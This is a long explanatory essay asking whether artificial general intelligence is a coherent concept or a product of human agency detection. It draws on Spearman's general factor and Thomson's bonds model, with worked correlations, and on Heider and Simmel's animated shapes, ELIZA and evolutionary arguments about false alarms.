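# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent idea, or an illusion of agency detection?

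## What it means to ask whether AGI is a coherent idea

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability across many kinds of task, with breadth usually judged by comparison with a human. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, systems that do one job such as playing chess. There are other definitions. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* uses the shorthand of a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value.

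In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers hotly debate whether AGI "means anything coherent at all", and that companies and governments are making large decisions based on it. The Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American, holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Others think AGI has already arrived. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they started from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

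People who call AGI incoherent may be making any of four complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Four complaints about a concept

A concept can contradict itself, as "round square" does, and then we know without looking that nothing fits it. *What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us About Human Level*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about "human-level intelligence". It models its argument on a paradox that the philosopher Bertrand Russell discovered about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If that set contains itself, then by definition it does not, and if it does not, then by definition it does. To show that human-level intelligence is contradictory in the same way, a critic of AGI would have to derive a similar contradiction, such as a machine that must both have human-level intelligence and lack it. Doubt about which humans to compare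 the machine with does not produce such a contradiction.

Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, found something close to a contradiction in the *Nature* commentary. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then describe requiring human tasks that need a body as anthropocentric bias. But this tension is in one argument, and they could remove it by changing a sentence.

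A concept can also lack a sharp boundary. A heap of a million grains is still a heap after losing one grain, but repeating that reasoning often enough leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. People still use words like "heap" successfully, which is partly why most theorists look for the flaw in the reasoning and keep the word.

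Much of what critics call incoherence in AGI is a lack of specification. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails to define a coherent property, because humans differ so much from one another and nobody has fixed the list of tasks, the way to combine the scores, or the resources allowed. All of that is true, but a stipulation would fill those gaps. If someone specified the median adult in one country, five hundred tasks, an hour for each and no internet, the phrase would have a definite meaning that might well be arbitrary but would not be contradictory. Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary and rely on clear cases instead: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite superhuman arithmetic.

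Having too many meanings is a slightly different problem from having one vague meaning. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey from two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted, and more test results do not settle that kind of disagreement.

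A concept can also be coherent even though nothing fits it. In 1859 the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier confirmed that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. He inferred that there was an unseen planet closer to the Sun, using the same kind of reasoning that had led him to predict Neptune. He named the planet Vulcan and calculated that it orbited 21 million kilometres from the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses until 1908, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, 43 arcseconds a century, without another planet. Vulcan was as precise an idea as Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) lists it alongside the round square, but only the round square could have been ruled out without observation.

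Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Her post is reproduced in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). On this view, the term refers to nothing real, and a richer scientific framework better explains what the term was meant to explain.

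How serious this problem is depends on what the term is used for. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, points out that "intelligence" can refer to observed behaviour or to an inner capacity that supposedly produces it, and that it is circular to infer the capacity from the behaviour and then use it to explain the behaviour. Phlogiston was a hidden cause. If general intelligence is one too, the comparison is fair and psychologists can test it. If AGI is only a level of performance, it doesn't depend on a hidden cause, and we can find out whether a machine qualifies by giving it the tasks. The absence of any such machine today would not settle much either, since the idea of an aeroplane was already coherent in 1850, when none existed.

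The remaining objection is that AGI's unity comes from the observer. The three stars of Orion's belt appear side by side, but they lie about 800, 1,300 and 900 light-years from Earth (NASA, *Discovering the Universe Through the Constellation Orion*). An observer elsewhere in the galaxy might see no belt. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that a configuration of stars becomes a constellation only when someone chooses it from all the possible ones. To say that every configuration is a constellation, Goodman (1984) wrote, is in effect to say that none is. Bruiger similarly says that intelligence is always "measured by someone with a particular yardstick for particular purposes".

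Research on real constellations suggests that something can be made by observers without being made up. In *Perceptual grouping explains similarities in constellations across cultures*, Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) compiled 605 star groups from 27 cultures and built a model that joins stars using only their brightness and their closeness in the sky. By their measure, 28% of the groups recurred across cultures, and the model captured 98% of those. However, a score of only 0.2 out of 1 counted as capture, and the model missed many Chinese and Western groups entirely. Still, people who look at the same sky tend to group it in similar ways, for reasons that an outsider can state. Human eyesight is part of the reason, and sometimes there is a physical reason too. Most of the bright stars of the Big Dipper travel together, as Infoplease's *The Constellations* notes. Goodman thought that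 people make stars as well as constellations, by drawing some boundaries and not others. If AGI is observer-made only in the sense that stars are, then calling it observer-made is a weak objection.

Evidence for one complaint therefore gives little support to the others. Whether a concept is vague does not settle whether anything fits it, since heaps exist although "heap" is vague, and the hypothetical planet Vulcan did not exist although it was precisely described. Similarly, the existence of seventy definitions of intelligence does not show that any of them contradicts itself, and a proof that "human-level" depends on the choice of yardstick does not show that no machine could meet the chosen one. Contradiction is the only exception, because if the idea of AGI contradicted itself, nothing could be an AGI, and no experiment would be needed to show that.

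### The sceptical case in steps

Sceptics who call AGI an illusion usually argue that its definition is faulty and also explain why people believe in it. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, lists "general intelligence" among the "pseudo-traits" that people see in themselves, inflate and project onto machines, and describes the resulting fears as a "theater of fictive agency". Rao does grant that the words loosely refer to something real. Salvaggio (2026) replied to Chen and colleagues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Several critics' arguments together form a case with three premises, a conclusion and a link that often goes unstated.

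| Part of the case | Claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| No central agent | Minds and AI systems consist of many processes with no agent at the centre. | From 1949: Minds without a central agent, and agents as useful approximations |
| Projection | People are disposed to see agents, sometimes where there are none. | From 1944: Agency detection and whether it explains belief in AGI |
| One general ability | Research on intelligence assumed a single ability behind many skills. | 1904 to 1939: Spearman's general factor and Thomson's alternative; From 1981: Whether intelligence research assumes the general factor it reports; From 2023: Testing language models for a general factor |
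| Unstated link | A generally intelligent machine would have to be an agent. | From 2008: Whether a generally capable system must be an agent |
| Conclusion | "AGI" is an illusion. | From 1997: Defining AGI, and proofs about its limits; 2025 and 2026: Whether AGI names anything, once companies say it is here |

The premise about central agents has credible support in the case of human minds. Meyer reports in *The mirror we built* that the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, drawing on Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simpler parts, treats the unified self as a useful predictive fiction. For machines, *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) argues that much "agentic AI" is a sophisticated facade. It also asks whether robust intelligence could come from systems that nobody describes as agents. That question makes sense only if intelligence is possible without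 an agent, so a reader could accept the paper's doubts about agents and still expect AGI.

Sceptics borrow from the study of religion to argue that people project agency onto machines. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that humans have an overactive mechanism for detecting agents, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies his proposal to chatbots. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that AI researchers face the same pressures as the public to see human traits in machines.

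The premise about general ability concerns the general factor, or g. This is a single statistical dimension that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Some critics say that psychologists have mistaken this summary for a real thing. Chen and colleagues do not answer these critics. They assume that humans have general intelligence and set the opposite view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, quotes the passage where they do this.

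Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they concern different things: whether there is an agent, whether there is one general ability, and how people came by their beliefs. A wheat market consists of many separate trades with nobody in charge, but the price of wheat is not an illusion. Wholes can have properties that their parts lack, which philosophers call emergence, so the absence of a central agent among the parts does not settle what the whole can do. A sceptic still needs the unstated premise that links this absence to a verdict on AGI.

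### Generality and agency

A system is more general the more kinds of task it can handle. An agent, as the term is used here, is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by supposing that it has goals and picks actions to reach them. (Usage varies; *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reserves "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture.) Neither property implies the other by definition, and it is easy to give examples of systems with both, either one alone, or neither.

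A human being is general and an agent. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, is an agent because its opponent can better predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to win, but it isn't general because it can only play chess. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is neither general nor an agent. It only turns a sequence into a shape, and supposing that it has a goal doesn't help anyone predict its output. Both programs went far beyond human level at one highly specific task (Taipei Times, 2025), so great skill isn't evidence of generality or agency.

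Chen and colleagues offer the Oracle of Delphi as an example of generality without agency, because it answers accurately but only when someone asks. The example is imaginary, so it shows that the two ideas can be separated in thought but leaves open whether an engineer could build one without the other. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, rejects even the separation in thought. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. On that view, the Oracle would lack general intelligence however accurate its answers were.

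If Conner is right, evidence that people merely imagine agency in machines is also evidence that those machines fall short of AGI, but if Chen and colleagues are right, a machine could be general even though every user who saw an agent in it was mistaken. OpenAI's charter makes autonomy a requirement by including "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. A sceptic who shows that a system has no autonomy has therefore shown that it is not AGI in OpenAI's sense, but has not yet shown anything about how broad its abilities are.

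### What the origin of a belief can show

The premise about projection works differently from the other two, because it is about believers and not about machines. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, argues in a similar spirit, tying belief in AGI to magical thinking and a desire for transcendence. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its form:

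1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth about the claim.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The obvious worry is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx held his views on alienation because of a painful skin disease. Even if he did, rejecting those views still requires finding a flaw in his reasons. But origins are sometimes relevant. Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin has no justification for the resulting belief, and a reasonable person who learns that a belief came from a coin toss gives it up.

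The causal premise is hard to establish because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The debunker has to show that the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. Someone might first take AGI seriously because a chatbot seemed like a person, and later study how such systems perform on a wide range of problems. If the later evidence now sustains the belief, its origin no longer matters. The debunker would have to show that the studying was itself rationalisation. The argument also relies on Barrett's mechanism, which is in doubt even in its original field. *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) reports strong critiques of it and little or no supporting evidence.

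A successful debunking argument also proves less than the word "illusion" suggests. Kahane says explicitly that such an argument can show that a belief is unjustified but cannot, on its own, show that it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person senses an agent in 95% of encounters with real agents and in 90% of encounters with things that are not agents. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a given machine was an agent, and who then had that feeling, should raise the estimate to about 21%. The feeling is very weak evidence that the machine is an agent, but it is not evidence against it. It would be evidence against it only if the feeling arose more often with things that are not agents than with real agents. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, examine the parallel move in the case of religion, where a debunker posits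 a process that tracks falsehood. An overactive agency detector does not track falsehood, because it responds to real agents as well as raising false alarms.

None of this bears on whether the concept of AGI is coherent. If someone had come to believe in Neptune by tossing a coin, the belief would have been unjustified, but the idea of Neptune would still have been coherent and the planet would still have existed.

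Both sides can also use debunking arguments. When Chen and colleagues accuse doubters of anthropocentric bias, meaning that they ask more of machines than of people, they are attributing disbelief to an off-track process. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that this is not a bias. He argued that a shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting the glance on learning that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes. Similarly, how a computer came to produce its answers is relevant to whether they show intelligence. This dispute is over Kahane's epistemic premise, and a sceptic who blames belief in AGI on agency detection has to establish the same premise about agency detection.

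## 1904 to 1939: Spearman's general factor and Thomson's alternative

The claim that one general ability lies behind many skills began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman inferred it from school marks and simple tests of the senses. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed with dice that the same pattern of scores could arise without any such ability. Sceptics about AGI often say that Spearman's general factor is a statistical summary that psychologists mistook for a real thing.

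### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose four pupils' marks, measured from the average, are −2, −1, 1 and 2 in arithmetic and −1, −2, 2 and 1 in grammar. Multiplying each pupil's two figures and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The squares of the figures add up to 10 in each subject. Dividing 8 by √(10 × 10) gives a correlation of 0.8. Identical marks would give 1, exactly opposite marks −1, and unrelated marks something near 0.

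Correlations describe differences between people. If all four pupils had the same marks, there would be nothing to correlate, even if they were all excellent at both subjects. A general factor is therefore meant to explain why some people do better than others. It does not measure how many kinds of task a person can do, which is what most definitions of AGI are about.

When psychologists give many mental tests to many people, they find that nearly all the correlations between tests are positive, a result they call the positive manifold. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, remarked that it is "really very difficult to discover negative correlations between mental tests". Arithmetic explains part of this difficulty. Two rankings can be opposites, but a third ranking that is the opposite of one of them must match the other. More generally, the average correlation among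 n tests cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.02 for 50 tests. However, the average could still be zero, and for mental tests it is well above that, so the positive manifold still needs an explanation.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, tested 123 people, most of them children. He began with the 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire. Each child judged which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier, and Spearman looked for the smallest difference the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To assess intelligence, he used a ranking of the children by cleverness in school, and had the two oldest children separately rank their schoolmates for common sense outside it.

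All nine correlations between the senses and the rankings were positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman thought the true correlation was much higher, because measurement errors lower correlations. To correct for this, he divided the average correlation between the two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. The average correlation was 0.25 among the senses and 0.55 among the rankings, so the corrected figure was 0.38 / √(0.25 × 0.55), or about 1. He concluded that whatever the rankings had in common was also what the senses had in common. The method was rough. At another school it gave 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and he averaged that with 0.96 from a different version of the formula to get 1.

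His argument rests mainly on a table from that other school, which prepared boys for Harrow. The table covers 22 boys who took music lessons, with their school ranks adjusted for age.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
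| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they shrink in nearly the same order along every row and down every column. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He inferred that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that the rest of each activity is specific to it. He put off asking what this function was.

Twenty-two boys are too few to establish such an exact pattern. By modern methods, a correlation of 0.70 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.87. The results also depended heavily on Spearman's adjustments. He gave the pitch test to 36 younger village children, and among those whom the schoolmaster had graded for intelligence, pitch and intelligence correlated at −0.25. The correlation became +0.41 only after he corrected for measurement error and age. He acknowledged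 in *General Intelligence* that his law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis".

### One factor and four tests

Factor analysis is a method for describing many correlated scores by a few unobserved variables. In its simplest form there is only one, which Spearman called g, and a person's score on a test is:

score = (loading × g) + specific part

Each test has a fixed loading, which measures how strongly its score depends on g. Each test's specific part is unrelated to g and to the specific part of any other test. If the scores and g each have an average of 0 and a variance (average squared deviation) of 1, the correlation between two tests is the average product of their scores. Multiplying this out gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero. The fourth is the product of the two loadings and g², and g² averages 1, so the correlation between two tests is the product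 of their loadings.

Take four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and write r₁₂ for the correlation between tests 1 and 2:

- r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.63, r₁₄ = 0.54
- r₂₃ = 0.56, r₂₄ = 0.48, r₃₄ = 0.42

The four tests can be split into pairs in more than one way. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₃₄ gives 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024, and multiplying r₁₃ by r₂₄ gives 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024. The results must be equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, called r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ the tetrad difference. If one factor accounts for a table, this difference should be zero for every set of four tests, but in many tables it isn't. For example, if two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.6, and every verbal test correlates with every spatial test at 0.2, the products are 0.36 and 0.04.

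A researcher can also work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In the example, r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first test's loading, 0.9. Three positive correlations will usually yield some set of loadings, whatever produced them, so checking the model requires a fourth test. The four school subjects in Spearman's table fit the model fairly well, with the three possible products at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. The sample of 22 boys was too small to tell whether the lower figure was due to chance.

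By 1927 Spearman had a formula for how far chance should push tetrad differences away from zero. He also recognised real exceptions. Crossing out every "a" on a page is so much like crossing out every "e" that the two tasks have more in common than g, and Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated too highly for g alone to explain. He called these extra shared elements group factors. But he judged tests to be "quite different" for as long as the tetrad equation held, and someone who applied that rule strictly could explain away any failure of the equation. The theory could still be refuted because he also claimed that such overlaps were rare and linked only obviously similar tasks. He soon had to admit a fairly broad overlap among tests of memorising.

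Spearman carefully defined g by where it could be found, as whatever is common to all the abilities that the tetrad equation connects. He compared this to betting on a playing card without seeing its face. The definition does not reify g, because it makes no claim about what g is. But the same book has a chapter on the hypothesis that g reflects a mental energy, which gives a critic more to object to.

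### Thomson's dice and bonds

Passing the tetrad test shows that one factor is enough to describe a table of correlations, but not that one factor produced it. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this with dice. Each die stood for a small independent cause, and a test's score was the total of the dice assigned to it. Tests that share dice therefore correlate, and the correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their dice counts. One test had 20 dice, another had 21, and they shared 5, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

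Thomson made ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each, and none belonged to more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if they were testing a class of 36 boys, and applied the check Spearman was then using. The check measured how nearly the columns of a correlation table were proportional to one another, and a general factor was supposed to give a value of about 1. The dice gave an average of 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson warned readers against concluding that general ability was "a fiction". He claimed that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from a set of overlapping smaller ones.

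Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman's reply compared them to prearranged cards and coins. In his later theory, Thomson left the arrangement to chance. Suppose that a mind contains a large number N of independent elements, all equally important. Thomson called them bonds and connected them loosely with nerve cells. Each test draws at random on some share p of them. The correlation between two tests follows in three steps:

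1. Test 1 uses p₁N bonds and test 2 uses p₂N.
2. Any bond that test 1 uses has a probability p₂ of being in test 2 as well, so on average the tests share p₁p₂N bonds.
3. By the same rule as for the dice, the correlation is p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N), which simplifies to √(p₁p₂).

With 10,000 bonds and shares of 0.81 and 0.64, the two tests use 8,100 and 6,400 bonds and share about 5,184. The correlation is 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72. If two more tests have shares of 0.49 and 0.36, all six correlations match those produced earlier by loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The tetrad differences are again zero, even though the model has no single ability that every test depends on. About 9% of the bonds are used in all four tests, but a fifth test that used half the pool would probably miss half of those.

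In his textbook, Thomson called the pattern a result "of the laws of chance and not of any psychological laws". That goes too far, because his explanation also depends on assumptions about the mind. Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, points out that chance produces the correlations only if the bonds help with the tests that use them and if very different tests draw on the same pool of bonds.

### What an all-positive table guarantees

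One argument for g, much weaker than Spearman's, is that the positive manifold by itself shows there is a single dominant ability. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, criticizes this argument in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*. The mistake is easiest to see in principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. The researcher chooses a weight for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted total of the scores varies as much as possible between people. This total is the first component.

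If all the correlations are positive, the weights in the first component must all have the same sign. The variance of the total is a sum of terms, each the product of two weights and the correlation between their tests. Two weights with opposite signs make a negative term. Making every weight positive would turn that term positive and leave the others no smaller, so a total with mixed signs cannot have the largest variance. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a general result about tables of positive numbers, gives the same result for any number of tests.

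For example, if four tests all correlate at 0.5, each weight is 0.5 and the variance of the weighted total is (4 × 0.25) + (12 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 2.5. The variances of the four tests add up to 4, so the first component holds 62.5% of the variance. This percentage is high because the correlations are positive and moderately large, and it would be the same whatever had caused them.

Turkheimer imagines two unrelated abilities, h and i. Suppose that two verbal tests load 0.8 on h and 0.3 on i, and two spatial tests do the reverse. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, and tests of different kinds at 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. Every correlation is positive and the first component accounts for 67% of the variance, more than in the previous example, even though the scores come from two unrelated abilities. The tetrad test detects the second ability because the products 0.73 × 0.73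 = 0.53 and 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 are unequal. Turkheimer says that no real set of ability tests has ever been shown to have one dimension by this stricter standard.

### Thurstone's primary abilities

When it takes more than one dimension to describe a table of correlations, the correlations do not determine where to draw the axes. Turkheimer compares the choice to latitude and longitude, which locate every point on a map, though other lines would work just as well. The table of verbal and spatial tests came from two unrelated abilities, but it is equally consistent with a general ability on which all four tests load about 0.78, plus a second dimension on which the verbal tests load +0.35 and the spatial tests −0.35.

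The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone preferred a description without a general ability. He rotated the factor axes until each test loaded heavily on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest, a condition he called simple structure. In 1938, after giving more than fifty tests to university students, he reported separate primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation and memory.

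Thurstone's early method forced the factors to be uncorrelated. When he dropped that requirement, the primary abilities correlated positively, as the tests did. A factor analysis of these correlated factors gives a higher-order general factor, which Thurstone accepted in the 1940s. The verbal and spatial table also fits this description, with a verbal ability and a spatial ability that correlate at about 0.66 because both depend on something more general. A century after Spearman's paper, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top.

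The consensus is about how to arrange the correlations, not what causes them, which was Thomson's question. Thomson had suggested that similar tests draw on the same "sub-pool" of bonds, which would also produce clusters of abilities. He also objected that using as few common factors as possible, as factor analysis does, maximizes the part of each score that is specific to its test. In one of his examples, these specific parts took up 41.7% of the variance under the one-factor model but only 5.8% under his. A theory of general ability that leaves so much variance to specific parts explains less than it appears to.

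### Spearman's replies, and what stayed undecided

Spearman objected that if every test drew on a very large number of bonds, all tests would correlate equally and all people would be equally able on average. Thomson answered that tests use different shares of the bonds, and that people also have some bonds and lack others. A better objection is that some of these shares seem too large. Spearman had estimated a correlation of 0.94 between general intelligence and the ability to tell two notes apart. On Thomson's model, telling notes apart would then use 0.94², or 88%, of the available bonds. Thomson could say that intelligence tests draw only on a sub-pool of fairly simple bonds, but it would still be strange for judging pitch to need nearly all of them. Spearman's figure came from a handful of boys and a generous correction, so the objection counts against Thomson only if better studies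 confirm the figure.

Eysenck (1987) brought similar evidence to the dispute, from reaction times and the brain's electrical responses. According to Tredoux, Eysenck found the bonds theory unlikely given such data, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought it too vague to refute directly. Simple tasks are a reasonable test of the theory because they should need few bonds. But even a task that used only 4% of the bonds would correlate at 0.2 with the total, so a weak link between reaction time and intelligence is consistent with Thomson's theory, while a strong link would be a problem for it.

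Tredoux's main argument is that the bonds are themselves pieces of general ability, "a gaggle of little gs", and the mathematics partly supports this. By the dice rule, the sum of all a person's bonds correlates with a test that uses a share p of them at pN / √(pN × N), or √p. For the four tests in the example this gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, exactly their loadings on Spearman's g. Thomson's model therefore does contain a quantity that behaves statistically like g, but it is a total, and a total can predict scores well without being a single cause. If g is one thing, improving it should raise scores on every test in proportion to the loadings. If g is a total of bonds, training could improve a few of them and raise scores only on the tests that use those bonds. A table of correlations from one round of testing cannot show which would happen.

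Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary also found, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". In a notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi tentatively suggests, as possible future work, looking beyond correlations to tell them apart. If a factor model has fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface within the space of all possible scores. Thomson's model, with more bonds than tests, does not seem to impose that restriction, though measurement noise would blur the difference.

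The sceptical case against AGI therefore rests on a premise about general ability that is weaker than it first appears. Thomson showed that the positive manifold does not establish a single general ability, but he did not show that there is none. If he was right about the bonds, people do many different things by using a large stock of small parts in different combinations, and nothing in his argument rules out a machine that is broadly capable in the same way.

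Thomson himself wavered about the general factor. Tredoux quotes his obituary of Spearman, where he conceded that "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence", and the 1950 edition of his textbook, where he allowed that g might come to have "a very real existence" by being useful and influential in people's lives. He removed the concessions in the fifth edition, published a year later.

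## From 1944: Agency detection and whether it explains belief in AGI

Sceptics argue that people are disposed to find agents where there are none, and that belief in AGI is one more case of this. The evidence for such a disposition goes back to a short film about two triangles and a disc.

### Heider and Simmel's film

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, and moving them slightly between frames. The only other object in the film was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

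Thirty-three of the women described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man goes to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining woman wrote almost entirely about triangles and rectangles, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes as people. All but one used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

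The viewers' interpretations depended on how the shapes moved. When one shape reached another and the other then moved off, they saw a blow, and reversing the film changed who hit whom. They always saw the shapes pushing the door, never the reverse. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes often moved by themselves and the door never did.

Heider and Simmel's film is weak evidence that people see agents by default, because they made it to convey a story. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) repeat this caution from earlier critics in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*. A fairer test includes shapes whose movements weren't designed to look purposeful. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) showed participants videos of shapes moving intentionally, randomly or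 mechanically. Participants reported intention in 96.2% of the intentional videos, 55.1% of the random ones and 10.3% of the mechanical ones.

So people often see purpose in random movement. How misleading this is depends on the alternative to an agent. Suppose the intentional videos represent real agents, and someone starts out 20% sure that a moving thing is an agent. If the alternative is mechanical movement, an impression of intention is about nine times as likely with an agent as without one, so their estimate should rise to about 70%. If the alternative is random movement, the impression is less than twice as likely with an agent, so their estimate should rise only to about 30%.

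### ELIZA

Words can give the same impression as movement. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence into parts around it, and inserted one of the parts into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out the word between "you" and "me" and return "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or reused one of the user's earlier remarks.

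ELIZA's main script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. Weizenbaum wrote that they also credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, all of which were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

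Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this was. He also thought that users who had to make too many excuses for odd replies would eventually change their minds about their partner. He suggested that the real test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear. ELIZA could not, because it discarded nearly everything that users typed. His work is good evidence that a fluent reply does not require understanding, but it does not show whether a harder test could detect understanding if it were there.

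### Why evolution might favour false alarms

In 1993 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that people make such mistakes because the world is ambiguous and other humans matter enormously to us, so it is useful to try a human interpretation first. In 2000 Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to agents in general. He argued that we evolved what he called a hyperactive agency detection device, which infers an agent from slight evidence. In his account, a second capacity then attributes beliefs and desires to the supposed agent. Barrett thought the resulting false alarms made people more receptive to ideas about gods and spirits. Andersen (2017) identified the basic argument of this literature as the claim that human perception is "hard-wired to be overly sensitive" to agents.

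The evolutionary argument compares the losses from two errors. Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from a predator with probability p. An animal that runs when nothing is there loses C(false alarm), and one that stays when a predator is there loses C(miss). Correct choices add no extra loss.

- Running has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm).
- Staying has an expected cost of p × C(miss).

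Running is cheaper when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Collecting the terms in p gives the rule that the animal should run when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a needless run costs 1 and a missed predator costs 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Now suppose p is 2%. Over a hundred such rustles, always running gives a total loss of 98, and always staying gives a total loss of 198. Running is the better policy even though 98 of the runs are needless. But the animal doesn't have to believe that a predator is there, just as people who insure their houses against fire don't expect one. Its best estimate is still 2%, and the calculation relies on that estimate being right.

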